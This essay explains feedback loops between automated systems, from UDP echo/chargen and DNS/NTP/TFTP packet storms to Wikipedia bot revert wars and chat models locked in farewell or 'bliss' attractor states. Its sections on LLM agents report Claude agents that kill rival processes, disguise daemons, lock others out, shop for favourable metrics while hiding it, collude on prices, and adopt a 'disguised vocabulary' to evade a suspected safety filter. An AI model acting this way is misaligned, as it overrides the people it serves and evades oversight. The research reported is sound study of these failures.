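The same loops occur between basic network services. The simplest example is a loop between two old test services, echo and chargen. Echo sends back whatever it receives, and chargen (short for "character generator") answers any message with a string of characters. Both can use UDP, a protocol for sending single packets without first setting up a connection. UDP has no built-in way to check the sender's address, so an attacker can forge it. If a packet sent to one service carries the other's address as its sender, the first service replies to the second, and each reply triggers another.

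In 1996, CERT, which coordinates responses to Internet security problems, warned in its advisory *UDP Port Denial-of-Service Attack* that attackers were already using programs to start such "packet storms". It recommended turning off echo and chargen and blocking them at the edge of the network, since hardly anyone needed them. Removing a responder is the most reliable way to end a loop, but services that the Internet depends on can't be removed.

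Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, found the same problem in three widely used services: DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses; NTP, which sets computers' clocks; and TFTP, which transfers files. Suppose one server sends an error message to another. The second can't process it as a request, so it replies with its own error message, and the first responds in the same way. An attacker can start this exchange with a single message that has a forged sender address. According to *Loop DoS*, a statement from their German research center, CISPA, even the attacker can't stop it afterwards.

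Network engineers had long used a hop limit in each packet to keep it from circulating forever. Each router reduces the limit by one and discards the packet if the limit reaches zero. But an answer is a new packet with a new limit, just as an automatic reply is a new email without the old Received lines, so the hop limit doesn't stop two servers from answering each other endlessly.

To find the loops, the researchers sent test messages to servers across the Internet, recorded the answers and looked for pairs of servers whose answers would trigger each other. They relayed messages between a sample of these pairs and confirmed a loop if more than 25 packets passed. They estimated from the share of confirmed pairs that about 98,000 DNS servers, 82,000 NTP servers and 19,000 TFTP servers could take part in a loop. Echo, chargen and four other old services bring the total to about 296,000, which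 CISPA rounds to 300,000.

The estimate could be too high or too low. A pair that stops after 30 replies would pass the test even though its loop ends, and the researchers couldn't let real servers run longer without causing the harm they were studying. Many of the DNS loops depend on the route the traffic takes. The largest group came mainly from censorship devices in Iran, which insert an answer when they detect a message about a blocked website, even if that message is itself an answer. Two addresses within Iran may not form a loop, because traffic between them doesn't have to pass through the devices. But the researchers tested only known DNS servers, and almost any Iranian address may be able to form a loop with a partner abroad.

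When CISPA published its statement in 2024, it knew of no attack of this kind on the newly studied services. Some servers, including about 1,900 running chargen, sent several answers to a single message, and a few sent hundreds. Traffic in a loop with such a server could grow exponentially.

Most of these loops would disappear if servers never answered an error reply with another error reply. Pan and colleagues note that the standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP already require servers not to answer errors or other servers' responses. All the NTP and TFTP loops they found consisted of error messages, so the servers in them were breaking an existing rule. A 2009 security notice had described such a loop in a popular NTP program, and Pan and colleagues think that some of the loops they found come from copies that nobody has updated. They also found about 53,000 echo servers and 23,000 chargen servers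 that still answered strangers, more than 25 years after CERT advised turning them off.

The rule also works only if a server can recognize an error. In a laboratory test, the researchers got a DNS server and a TFTP server to loop with each other. Neither could parse the other's format, so each treated the other's error message as a malformed request and replied with an error. This could happen even if both servers followed a rule against answering errors in their own protocol. The researchers suggest that servers not reply to anything malformed, which would stop this loop too. But a client that made a mistake in its request would then get no explanation, and its developer would have to work out why the server wasn't answering.

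## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

In 2017, two teams of researchers counted how often Wikipedia's bots undo each other's edits. One team described conflicts that lasted for years, while the other found that most of the reverts were routine maintenance.

A Wikipedia bot typically goes through a list of pages and changes whatever matches its rule. It might repair a broken footnote, add a date to a notice or undo vandalism. A simple bot checks only the current text, so it can't distinguish a person's writing from another bot's. In 2014, bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions.

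### How two correct bots undo each other

The links between language editions caused most of these reverts. Until 2013, each article stored its own links. The English article on Japan contained hidden lines that pointed to "Japon" in French and to the matching articles in other languages, and the French article had a similar list. A topic with articles in 50 languages needed 50 × 49 = 2,450 links, and renaming one article put 49 of them out of date. People maintained the links by hand at first, and bots later took over.

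Suppose an editor renames the English article "Japan–U.S. relations" by adding spaces around the dash, and another editor later removes them.

1. After the first renaming, the French article still points to the old title. Bot A finds the outdated link and replaces it.
2. Months later, the second renaming makes Bot A's link outdated. Bot B replaces it with the original title.
3. The French page now matches the version from before Bot A's edit, so a program that compares versions counts a revert of Bot A by Bot B.

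Both edits were correct when the bots made them. People triggered them by renaming the article, and the exchange then ends because Bot A has nothing left to fix.

Two bots can keep undoing each other's edits only if their rules or data still differ after each edit. If Bot B used a list of titles that its owner downloaded before an article was renamed, it would restore the old link every time Bot A corrected it. The bots could also follow different rules. One language edition might cover a town and its district in a single article while another has an article for each. One bot could then link the single article to the town and the other could link it to the district, and either choice would be defensible.

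*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a loop between two bots. In August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator instructed a bot called Cydebot to move the articles to the new category, but forgot to remove an old redirect (a page that forwards one title to another) from the long name to the short one. Another bot, RussBot, followed the redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot then moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed and removed the redirect.

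The other loop arose because two bots formatted the same links differently. Mathbot maintained index pages of mathematical topics and wrote each article's name twice, once as the link's target and once as its display text. FrescoBot removed the duplicate names, and Mathbot restored them at its next daily update. Readers saw the same link either way. The two bots made 41 back-and-forth reverts between April 2010 and October 2012, when Mathbot's developer fixed the problem after another editor raised it.

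### Counting reverts

Tsvetkova and colleagues identified 1,549 bots in data from 13 language editions, covering roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. They gave every version of every article a hash, a short code that is in practice the same only for identical texts. If a hash reappeared, someone had restored an earlier version. The researchers counted this as a revert of whoever had made the first edit after that version. They treated bots with the same owner as one and left out self-reverts and reverts between a bot and its owner.

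Over the ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted each other an average of three times. But bots also edit far more than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Bots averaged 24 reverts on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese, a gap that disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of edits. The University of Oxford's press release, *Computer bots are like humans, having fights lasting years*, gave the English bots' figure as three times the human rate, but the averages differ by a factor of 35, and neither is a rate per edit.

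The typical time between successive reverts by a pair of bots was about a month. For pairs of people, the most common intervals were two minutes, 24 hours and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute the difference partly to bots working through articles systematically, with a required pause between edits. People can watch a few articles with tools that report changes live and react immediately.

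The researchers interpreted the reverts as conflict. They thought well-meant bots could end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because volunteers create and run them without a formal way to coordinate with other owners. The number of reverts between bots rose over the decade. The share of bot pairs that reverted each other did not fall, which the researchers took as a sign that owners had not become faster at spotting conflicts.

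"Even Good Bots Fight" acknowledges that reverts between bots were a small part of what bots did, and that most came from bots that maintained links between language editions. The articles with the most of these reverts, such as those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, tended to be the same in every language. Renaming an article would produce the same pattern if it led bots to repair links in every other edition.

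### Sorting reverts by purpose

Geiger and Halfaker objected that a revert shows only that a text returned to an earlier state. Their main counterexample is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days in March 2013. Addbot was removing language links that Wikipedia no longer needed. Volunteers on many editions had approved the task in advance, but measured by reverts, it would be the largest bot fight on record.

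For their replication, Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset from seven language editions, running to the end of 2016. It contains 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles. They investigated individual cases to find out what each bot was doing. They then used more than 60 text patterns to sort the rest by edit summary, the short note that a bot leaves with each edit, and checked random samples by hand. The reverts in English articles broke down as follows:

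| What the reverting bot was doing | Share of reverts |
|---|---|
| Updating or removing language links | 49.4% |
| Repairing redirects | 45.2% |
| Other routine work, such as notices and categories | 2.6% |
| Taking part in an identified bot fight | 1.4% |
| Something else, with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |

Tsvetkova and her co-authors had given journalists one case of these redirect repairs as an example of conflict. In February 2009, an editor renamed the English article on relations between Japan and the United States. This left an older title redirecting to another redirect, and within five hours Xqbot had pointed it straight to the article. Seven months later, someone changed the name back, and DarknessBot pointed the older title to the restored name, reverting Xqbot's edit. The two bots ran identical code for this task. DarknessBot also repaired the other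 redirects to the article within minutes, which added 24 more reverts to the count.

Other reverts were steps in a planned routine. If an administrator locks a page for a week, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the week ends. On a page where bots and people report suspected vandals to administrators, other bots clear each report once an administrator has dealt with it. That page accounts for 54,946 reverts between bots.

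Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the reverts in articles were real conflict, counting every revert they couldn't classify. For a narrower estimate, they kept only reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and involved a pair of bots with more than one revert on the same page. After they removed routine work, 3,007 reverts remained, or about 0.5%.

### What the two counts support

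The researchers also differ in what they count as an exchange. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker also looked at each page separately. If DarknessBot reverts Xqbot's redirect repair on one page and Xqbot reverts DarknessBot's on another, the two bots appear to take turns reverting each other across the encyclopedia, but each page has only one revert. The finding that bots revert each other more evenly than people do therefore doesn't show that one revert triggered the next.

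A feedback loop requires such a trigger, and the page-by-page figures suggest that it was rare. In 93.9% of the reverts in articles, the other bot never reverted back on the same page. Geiger and Halfaker's totals imply a loop gain below 0.04, meaning that each revert triggered an average of fewer than 0.04 further reverts on the same page. But this average combines hundreds of thousands of exchanges that ended at once with a few that had a gain of one, such as the exchange between Mathbot and FrescoBot, which would have continued indefinitely if nobody had noticed.

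The 0.5% estimate also has weaknesses. It excludes loops in which each bot takes more than 180 days to respond, and it covers 2013, when the removal of old language links added a huge number of harmless reverts to the total. But even without work on language links, the identified fights make up only about 2.7% of the remaining reverts in English articles.

Edit summaries can mislead too, because they describe what a developer meant the bot to do. In July 2016, Cyberbot II was supposed to rescue footnotes with dead links by adding archived copies, but a bug made it delete part of the footnote instead. It still described these edits as rescues in its summaries. AnomieBOT restored the text each time. Geiger and Halfaker caught this by examining the edits, but a sorting method based only on summaries would have counted the deletions as maintenance.

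Both researchers had volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Their experience helped them recognize routine work but also gave them a stake in how well Wikipedia governs its bots. They published their code and samples so that others could check the classification. They knew the other language editions less well than the English one, and left about 5% of the reverts in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese articles unclassified.

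Their evidence nevertheless strongly suggests that most reverts between bots are not conflicts. Tsvetkova and colleagues' broader claim, that well-meant bots can undo each other's work for years, holds for a small number of pairs. Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, still writes in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) that bots can contribute to persistent conflicts with people and other machines.

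A smaller follow-up also found no conflict between bots. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, two students, Newcomb and Mangane, examined samples of edits that four busy bots made on English Wikipedia in January 2019. One, AvicBot, had reverted nearly all of its own roughly 6,000 edits because it kept updating lists. Another had malfunctioned and put football players in the wrong category. But the study counted only reverts made within 24 hours of the original edit, so it would have missed most of FrescoBot's changes to Mathbot's pages.

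### Why slow loops go unnoticed

Mathbot and FrescoBot made 41 reverts in two and a half years, an average of about one every three weeks. AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II made 41 on a single page about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic in four days, an average of one every two hours or slightly more.

The slower bot limits how often the two revert each other. Mathbot updated its lists every day, but FrescoBot changed them only every month or two, so Mathbot usually had nothing to restore. If FrescoBot had also run daily, the pair could have made about 1,800 reverts in the same period. As with slow mail responders, the loop continues despite the delay, but two edits a month put no noticeable load on a server that handles edits from thousands of people.

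They are also easy to overlook. Wikipedia's default list of recent changes leaves out edits by approved bots, and someone reading a page's history may see only one of these reverts among many other edits. In Mathbot's case, the article looked the same before and after, so readers had no reason to complain.

A bug in Cyberbot II damaged footnotes on 15 pages, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times in total. Several editors reported the problem, and the developer quickly switched off Cyberbot II, fixed it and restarted it. The developer had to correct only one program because neither bot changed its methods to override the other, whereas LLM agents with incompatible tasks have changed theirs.

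### One record instead of 2,450 links

In early 2013, many language editions began to take their language links from Wikidata, a shared database in which each topic has one record listing the article's title in each language. For a topic with articles in 50 languages, 50 entries replace 2,450 separate links, and renaming an article requires changing one entry instead of 49 pages. Bots no longer have to keep dozens of copies in agreement, and the article text no longer contains the links they used to change back and forth.

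Tsvetkova and colleagues believed this ended the conflict they observed, since language links accounted for most of it. They left open whether the conflict continued among bots that moved to Wikidata. A shared record prevents copies from becoming inconsistent, but two bots with different rules can still keep changing the same entry.

On Chinese Wikipedia, reverts between bots in articles fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. On the English edition they fell from 99,694 to 13,245, close to the 2010 total of 13,512. Much of the 2013 peak came from the removal of the old links. Editors were still renaming articles afterward, and bots still had to repair the redirects. The dispute over footnotes between AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II, the most intense in Geiger and Halfaker's data, happened three years after the move to Wikidata.

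### Approval, limits and blocks

On English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group has reviewed bots in some form since 2004. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator needs the group's approval for each task a bot performs, apart from limited tests and work on the operator's own pages. The request must state precisely what the bot will do and show that other editors support it. The group usually allows a short trial first, and the operator has to review the edits and repair any mistakes. The bot must be harmless and useful, have a separate account clearly identified as a bot's, and leave informative edit summaries. The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does.

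Wikipedia's bot policy doesn't require a test against other bots. A reviewer may know of another bot that works on the same pages, but a short trial could easily miss one that visits once a month, as FrescoBot does.

Wikipedia bots are normally limited to 20 edits a minute and need explicit approval to go faster. The limit protects the servers and gives people time to review edits, but it doesn't restrict how often a bot may revert the same page. On the page about the Central African Republic, AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II together made only about ten reverts a day.

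One rule addresses loops like Mathbot's more directly. Bots should not usually make edits that change the underlying code but nothing readers see, unless the same edit also makes a more substantial change. Under the policy, reverting such an edit counts as another edit of this kind, and people should contact the operator instead. FrescoBot's removal of duplicate link text would probably fall under this rule today. For language links, bots should now use Wikidata, and they may remove a link from an English article only if Wikidata already has it.

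Editors can also tag a page to keep bots away, but the tag works only on bots programmed to check for it. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, though the policy doesn't require one. If a bot has no stop button or the problem is urgent, editors can ask an administrator to block its account. A block doesn't depend on the bot's code, so it can stop an approved bot that malfunctions as well as one that was never approved.

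These rules work best when operators apply for approval and answer complaints. In March 2026, editors discovered that an account called TomWikiAssist was run by an unapproved LLM agent. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, one editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in agents built on Anthropic's Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account. Someone tried the string again about a week later, but it had no effect, and an editor found evidence that the operator had since changed the agent's code. The blocked agent could still write on its own talk page until Wikipedia removed that access too.

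Some editors argued that the existing rule on bot-like editing already covered such agents. Others replied that the rule was meant for fast, large-scale editing, while an LLM agent can work at a human pace. Later that month, editors banned LLM-generated text from new and existing articles, except for suggested refinements to an editor's own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The ban applies regardless of editing speed, but someone still has to recognize that text is LLM-generated to enforce it.

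## LLM agents given incompatible tasks on one system

When another bot reverts its edit, a Wikipedia bot can only make the same edit again, but an LLM agent with access to a computer can also shut down the program that keeps undoing its work or lock out whoever runs it. Anthropic tested how far agents go to complete their tasks when they can't all succeed.

### Three languages for one backend

The researchers set up four virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. One held an application's backend, or server side, written in the programming language Python. Each of the other three ran a copy of the same Claude model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for software work. One copy had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. The researchers did not tell the copies about each other and watched them for four hours. They repeated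 this 120 times with each model.

Each task alone is ordinary software work, but the tasks can't all be completed because one backend can't move entirely to three languages. Only the people who assigned the tasks could say which language they preferred, so the best an agent could do was notice the conflict, stop and ask them.

### From redeployment to lockout

The details varied between runs, but the escalation went roughly like this:

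1. An agent puts its version of the backend into service. Another agent, doing its own job, replaces it with a version in a different language.
2. The first agent finds its work gone and restores it. So far, the two behave like a pair of bots that revert each other.
3. The agent concludes that someone is interfering on purpose. Every model the researchers tested quickly made this assumption.
4. It starts to act against the others. It shuts down their programs, writes scripts that keep shutting them down, and disguises its own programs so that the others won't find them.
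5. One agent takes away the others' access to the machine, and they can no longer respond.

The assumption in step 3 is only partly right. The other agents are removing the first agent's work, but only because their own instructions require it. Once the first agent retaliates, the hostility it assumed becomes real. The others find a disguised script killing their programs, which no migration task would explain, so they have good reason to think someone is hostile.

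Each new measure also addresses a weakness in the previous one. A restored version lasts only until the next deployment. Shutting down a rival's program works until the rival restarts it, and a script that repeatedly shuts it down fails if the program has a new name. Revoking the rival's access stops all of these moves. It also ends the exchange, so the loop gain drops to zero when one agent does the most damage to the others.

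Some agents considered the harm they might cause before acting. The Mythos Preview agent that feared an "infinite deploy war" also wrote that revoking access might hurt "real colleagues", so it had not ruled out that people were using the other accounts. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled, and some may have been livelocks, in which every component keeps working but the system as a whole makes no progress.

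Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or did not end, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

In many of the truces, the agents realized that the others were following conflicting instructions. They apologized in text files or code-change notes, removed their hostile scripts, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity but that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

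The conflict also ends without a lockout if two agents decide that further escalation would be wrong and withdraw, but this rewards the least scrupulous agent, which gets to finish its migration.

### Why the more capable models were not simply more peaceful

Anthropic counted truces by how runs ended, so the truce figure includes some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent locked the others out, later restored their access and then agreed to a truce. A quick settlement may also involve harsh measures, because an agent that knows the system well can find a decisive measure sooner.

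Even a truce between agents can leave users worse off than they realize. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up their migrations. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, objects that the agents negotiated away what two of the three users had asked for.

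Two users had to be disappointed, and a performance test is a better way to choose them than a lockout. But a user might want TypeScript because the company's programmers know it, and a speed test wouldn't take that into account. The 98% includes both tournaments and truces in which the agents stop and ask, but only the truces of that kind leave the choice to people.

Anthropic concludes that the ability to settle conflicts is separate from other capabilities. It depends partly on whether a model anticipates how others will interpret and react to its actions, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. That may be right, but comparing a few models from one company can't show whether Mythos 5 made more truces because it was more capable or because its training encouraged cooperation.

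Training can affect how agents treat rivals. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behavior to business training and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

Another experiment in Anthropic's study suggests that newer models sometimes avoid conflict by avoiding each other. Teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. In the largest teams, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but few of these made it into the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively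 on each other's files and still got most changes accepted. In the migration experiment, the agents couldn't avoid each other because there was only one backend.

Research on other companies' models also finds no simple link between capability and cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model a game in which each copy needed information that others held. The researchers instructed the copies to maximize the group's revenue, and sharing carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a program that always asked and always shared, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50%. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its main problem seemed to be that it didn't pass on what others needed.

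The evidence has gaps, however. When software made the requests instead, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%, so the automation may have changed the behavior it was meant to isolate. The correlation between capability and performance was close to zero (0.16), but a sample of only eight models, all from 2025, could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks and also found no clear trend. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in safety between single agents and teams on one task and the smallest on another. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, because agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. The migration agents had a different problem, since each took full responsibility for its own task but didn't take any responsibility for the shared machine.

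### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that checked up to 30 times a second whether the agents' jobs could run. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

An agent can win more slots by asking more often. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second, and the first to ask after a slot opens gets it. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and wins about 77% of the slots. If all ten do the same, each wins a tenth of the slots again, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. Any agent that then slows down alone wins fewer slots.

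People crowd each other out in this way too, but they seldom all choose the same method at once. Some would ask faster, while others would complain to the administrator or come back at night. Anthropic describes agents as "low variance" by comparison. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, based on the text in its context window. Copies of one model that read nearly the same text assign nearly the same probabilities, so they are likely to make the same choice even if they never communicate.

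In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". That is the expected number if each agent independently had a 60% chance of choosing that name. In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, the agents all switched to betrayal at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

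Agents can make the same choice without a feedback loop. The 18 agents didn't choose the name in response to each other, and the agents in the queue experiment may have decided on rapid requests independently. But copies that make the same choice also tend to respond to trouble in the same way. If one agent reacts to a rejected request by asking more often, the others will too, which leads to more rejections. In the migration experiment, all three copies tended to see lost work as a hostile act, so no calmer agent was there to interrupt the escalation early.

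Similar agents don't always end up in conflict. The researchers also had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Customers would have paid more because the agents weren't competing, though prices didn't spiral as they had between the two booksellers.

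Anderson argues that such correlated behavior increases the danger of misconduct that depends on the situation, because a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead many. He recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from another family. He also describes agents influencing each other directly. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one justified continuing by noting that its peers were doing it.

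### Assigned and accidental conflicts

The migration experiment shows how a conflict can unfold, but it doesn't measure how often conflicts occur, because the researchers created this one themselves. They also gave the agents administrator rights. Without the right to change other accounts, an agent could still have replaced the others' versions, but it couldn't have locked anyone out. The outcomes therefore depend on the setup as well as the model. Anthropic also expects behavior to vary more outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different developers.

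But Anthropic writes, without naming a case, that a behavior it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes a case that fits, although it may not be the one the researchers had in mind.

In one case, Mythos 5 agents were working on math problems, and a fault in the harness sometimes started several of them in the same directory. These agents shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call the model. Many of them killed the others and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They disguised their programs, launched decoys and wrote background scripts to remove duplicates.

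These agents' goals were compatible, since one agent's solution to a math problem doesn't undo another's, but sharing resources was enough to cause conflict. Some agents mistakenly blamed a safety filter, which they thought was shutting them down over keywords in their reasoning. They tried to evade it by switching to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The agents ran on Mythos 5, the same model that reached a truce in nearly every run of the later experiment.

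Agents that share a system don't always conflict. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work on the same code with a common goal. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, that could build the Linux kernel.

Everyday tasks for different users fall between these extremes. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments where users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, so the problem isn't limited to Claude or to tasks designed to be incompatible.

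There is still no useful estimate of how often agents sabotage each other in ordinary use. Anthropic observed only one case like that of the math agents while monitoring most of its internal use of Mythos 5, and estimates that such behavior occurs in well under one in 10,000 model outputs. But most of those outputs presumably came from agents that didn't share a workspace, and the rate could be much higher among agents that do.

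## Why two chat models keep replying

Two chat models can keep an exchange going without conflicting tasks, or any task at all. If a program passes every message between them, they can say goodbye for dozens of turns while agreeing that they should stop.

### How a goodbye becomes a loop

*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a harness of about 300 lines, built for a weekend experiment, that connects two copies of a Claude model. Each copy is instructed to be a helpful assistant.

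1. The harness sends copy A the words "Hello there" as if a user had written them.
2. It passes A's answer to copy B, again as a user's message.
3. It passes B's answer back to A, collects A's reply and returns to step 2.

The harness never checks the content of the messages, and it runs until someone interrupts it from the keyboard. Each message therefore triggers exactly one reply, a loop gain of one, even if a model writes that it is leaving.

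A model that receives such a call generates tokens until it produces a special token that ends its turn. It can keep the reply short, but it can't prevent the next call. In Zhang's runs, Sonnet 4.5's farewells shrank from paragraphs to sentences, then to "Goodbye.", then to thumbs-up emojis, and finally to the words "[No response]", which the harness still delivered as a message. Opus 4.6 ended up sending invisible characters, which also make up a message.

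Zhang argues that the models are stuck because they can't generate zero tokens. A model does have to generate at least an end-of-turn token, but its reply can contain no text. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, 2026) records a conversation in which two copies of Opus 4.5 agreed that they had reached a natural end, said goodbye and exchanged several empty messages. The harness kept calling them. One copy then remarked that trading silence was just the loop in its final form, and the goodbyes resumed. The conversation would have ended if the harness had treated an empty reply as the end.

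Training probably contributes too. Chat models learn from example conversations in which an assistant answers each user message, and from ratings of such answers. Few of these examples, if any, show that the assistant should sometimes not reply. Zhang concludes that the trained habit of answering is stronger than the models' stated intention to stop. The experiment can't confirm this, because even a model without the habit would have had to return something each time.

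The remaining cause is the farewell. The polite answer to a goodbye is another goodbye, and a model that explains why it is about to stop gives the other model one more message to answer. Each farewell also stays in the conversation history, where it makes further farewells more likely. Two people on the phone have the same problem, but they solve it by hanging up, which leaves nothing to answer. The copies of Sonnet 4.5 could describe the loop precisely, and could even explain that describing it kept it going, but their harness gave them no way to end the conversation.

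A loop of this kind doesn't need a second model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (April 2026), the document that accompanies the model, reports tests in which a user sent only "hi", over and over. The model seemed confused for about seven turns. It then invented stories, newsletters or fun facts and developed them for 50 to 100 turns, until its replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi". Because the user's messages never changed, the model produced both the elaboration and the decline by itself.

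### Attractor states

An attractor state is a pattern that conversations between models drift into from many starting points and then rarely leave. The term comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom and rolls back after a light push, though a hard push can send it over the rim. *mapping llm attractor states* likewise describes patterns that resist disturbance only up to a point. To show that a pattern is an attractor state, a researcher has to vary the starting point and also disturb the conversation once it has settled, but most of the experiments only vary the starting point.

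The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Two copies of Opus 4 with no task would discuss consciousness, then thank each other profusely, then exchange spiritual phrases and emojis. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the card, this happened in 90–100% of open-ended conversations between copies. It also happened within 50 turns in about 13% of test interactions where the model had a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role, according to a passage of the card that a reader quotes on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

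Scott Alexander suggests in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that a slight bias, too small to notice in a single answer, can grow out of control when a model keeps building on its own output. If each message were 5% more effusive than the one before, the effusiveness would be about 19 times as strong after 60 messages. The two booksellers' prices rose in the same way, but effusiveness reaches a ceiling once the conversation consists entirely of emojis. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict which bias will dominate.

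Later Claude models drift elsewhere. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each model, starting with variations on the statement that they could act freely. These were common endings:

| Model | How the conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | All-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Single emojis | 66% |
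| Opus 4.6 | Single emojis | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The topics also changed, with consciousness the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Anthropic found no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward. The gap between 32% for Opus 4.1 and 90–100% for Opus 4 may come partly from how they were counted. The later card counts only endings in one style, while the earlier figure may include conversations that merely turned to consciousness and gratitude.

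*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reported the bliss state in models from four companies. The researchers had each of seven models talk to a copy of itself five times, for 60 messages each time. A judge model sorted stretches of each conversation into six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", as bliss. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached bliss within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

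The result for Sonnet 4.5 appears to contradict Anthropic's card, but the two experiments used different opening prompts, and a conversation that dwindles to a few emojis could count as symbolic compression in one and as an emoji ending in the other. Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, so it rated its own conversations as well as those of other models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt. Their data only partly support this, because three of the seven models mostly avoided the state and all the conversations started from an open-ended invitation to explore.

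Models also gave more safe answers to harmful requests after these conversations, and the gains were larger when the conversation had reached bliss. But the bliss conversations came mostly from different models than the rest, and DeepSeek also gave fewer unsafe answers after a conversation about arithmetic. Any long, calm exchange may have much the same effect.

aryaj and colleagues looked at a wider range of models, using five opening prompts and 30 turns. Their examples are easy to tell apart. GPT-5.2 designs systems and then refines them through endless numbered versions. Grok drifts into what they call word salad. One model spent 30–50% of its turns on an elaborate goodbye. Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, had no characteristic pattern in its final form, though some of its conversations ended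 in farewell loops.

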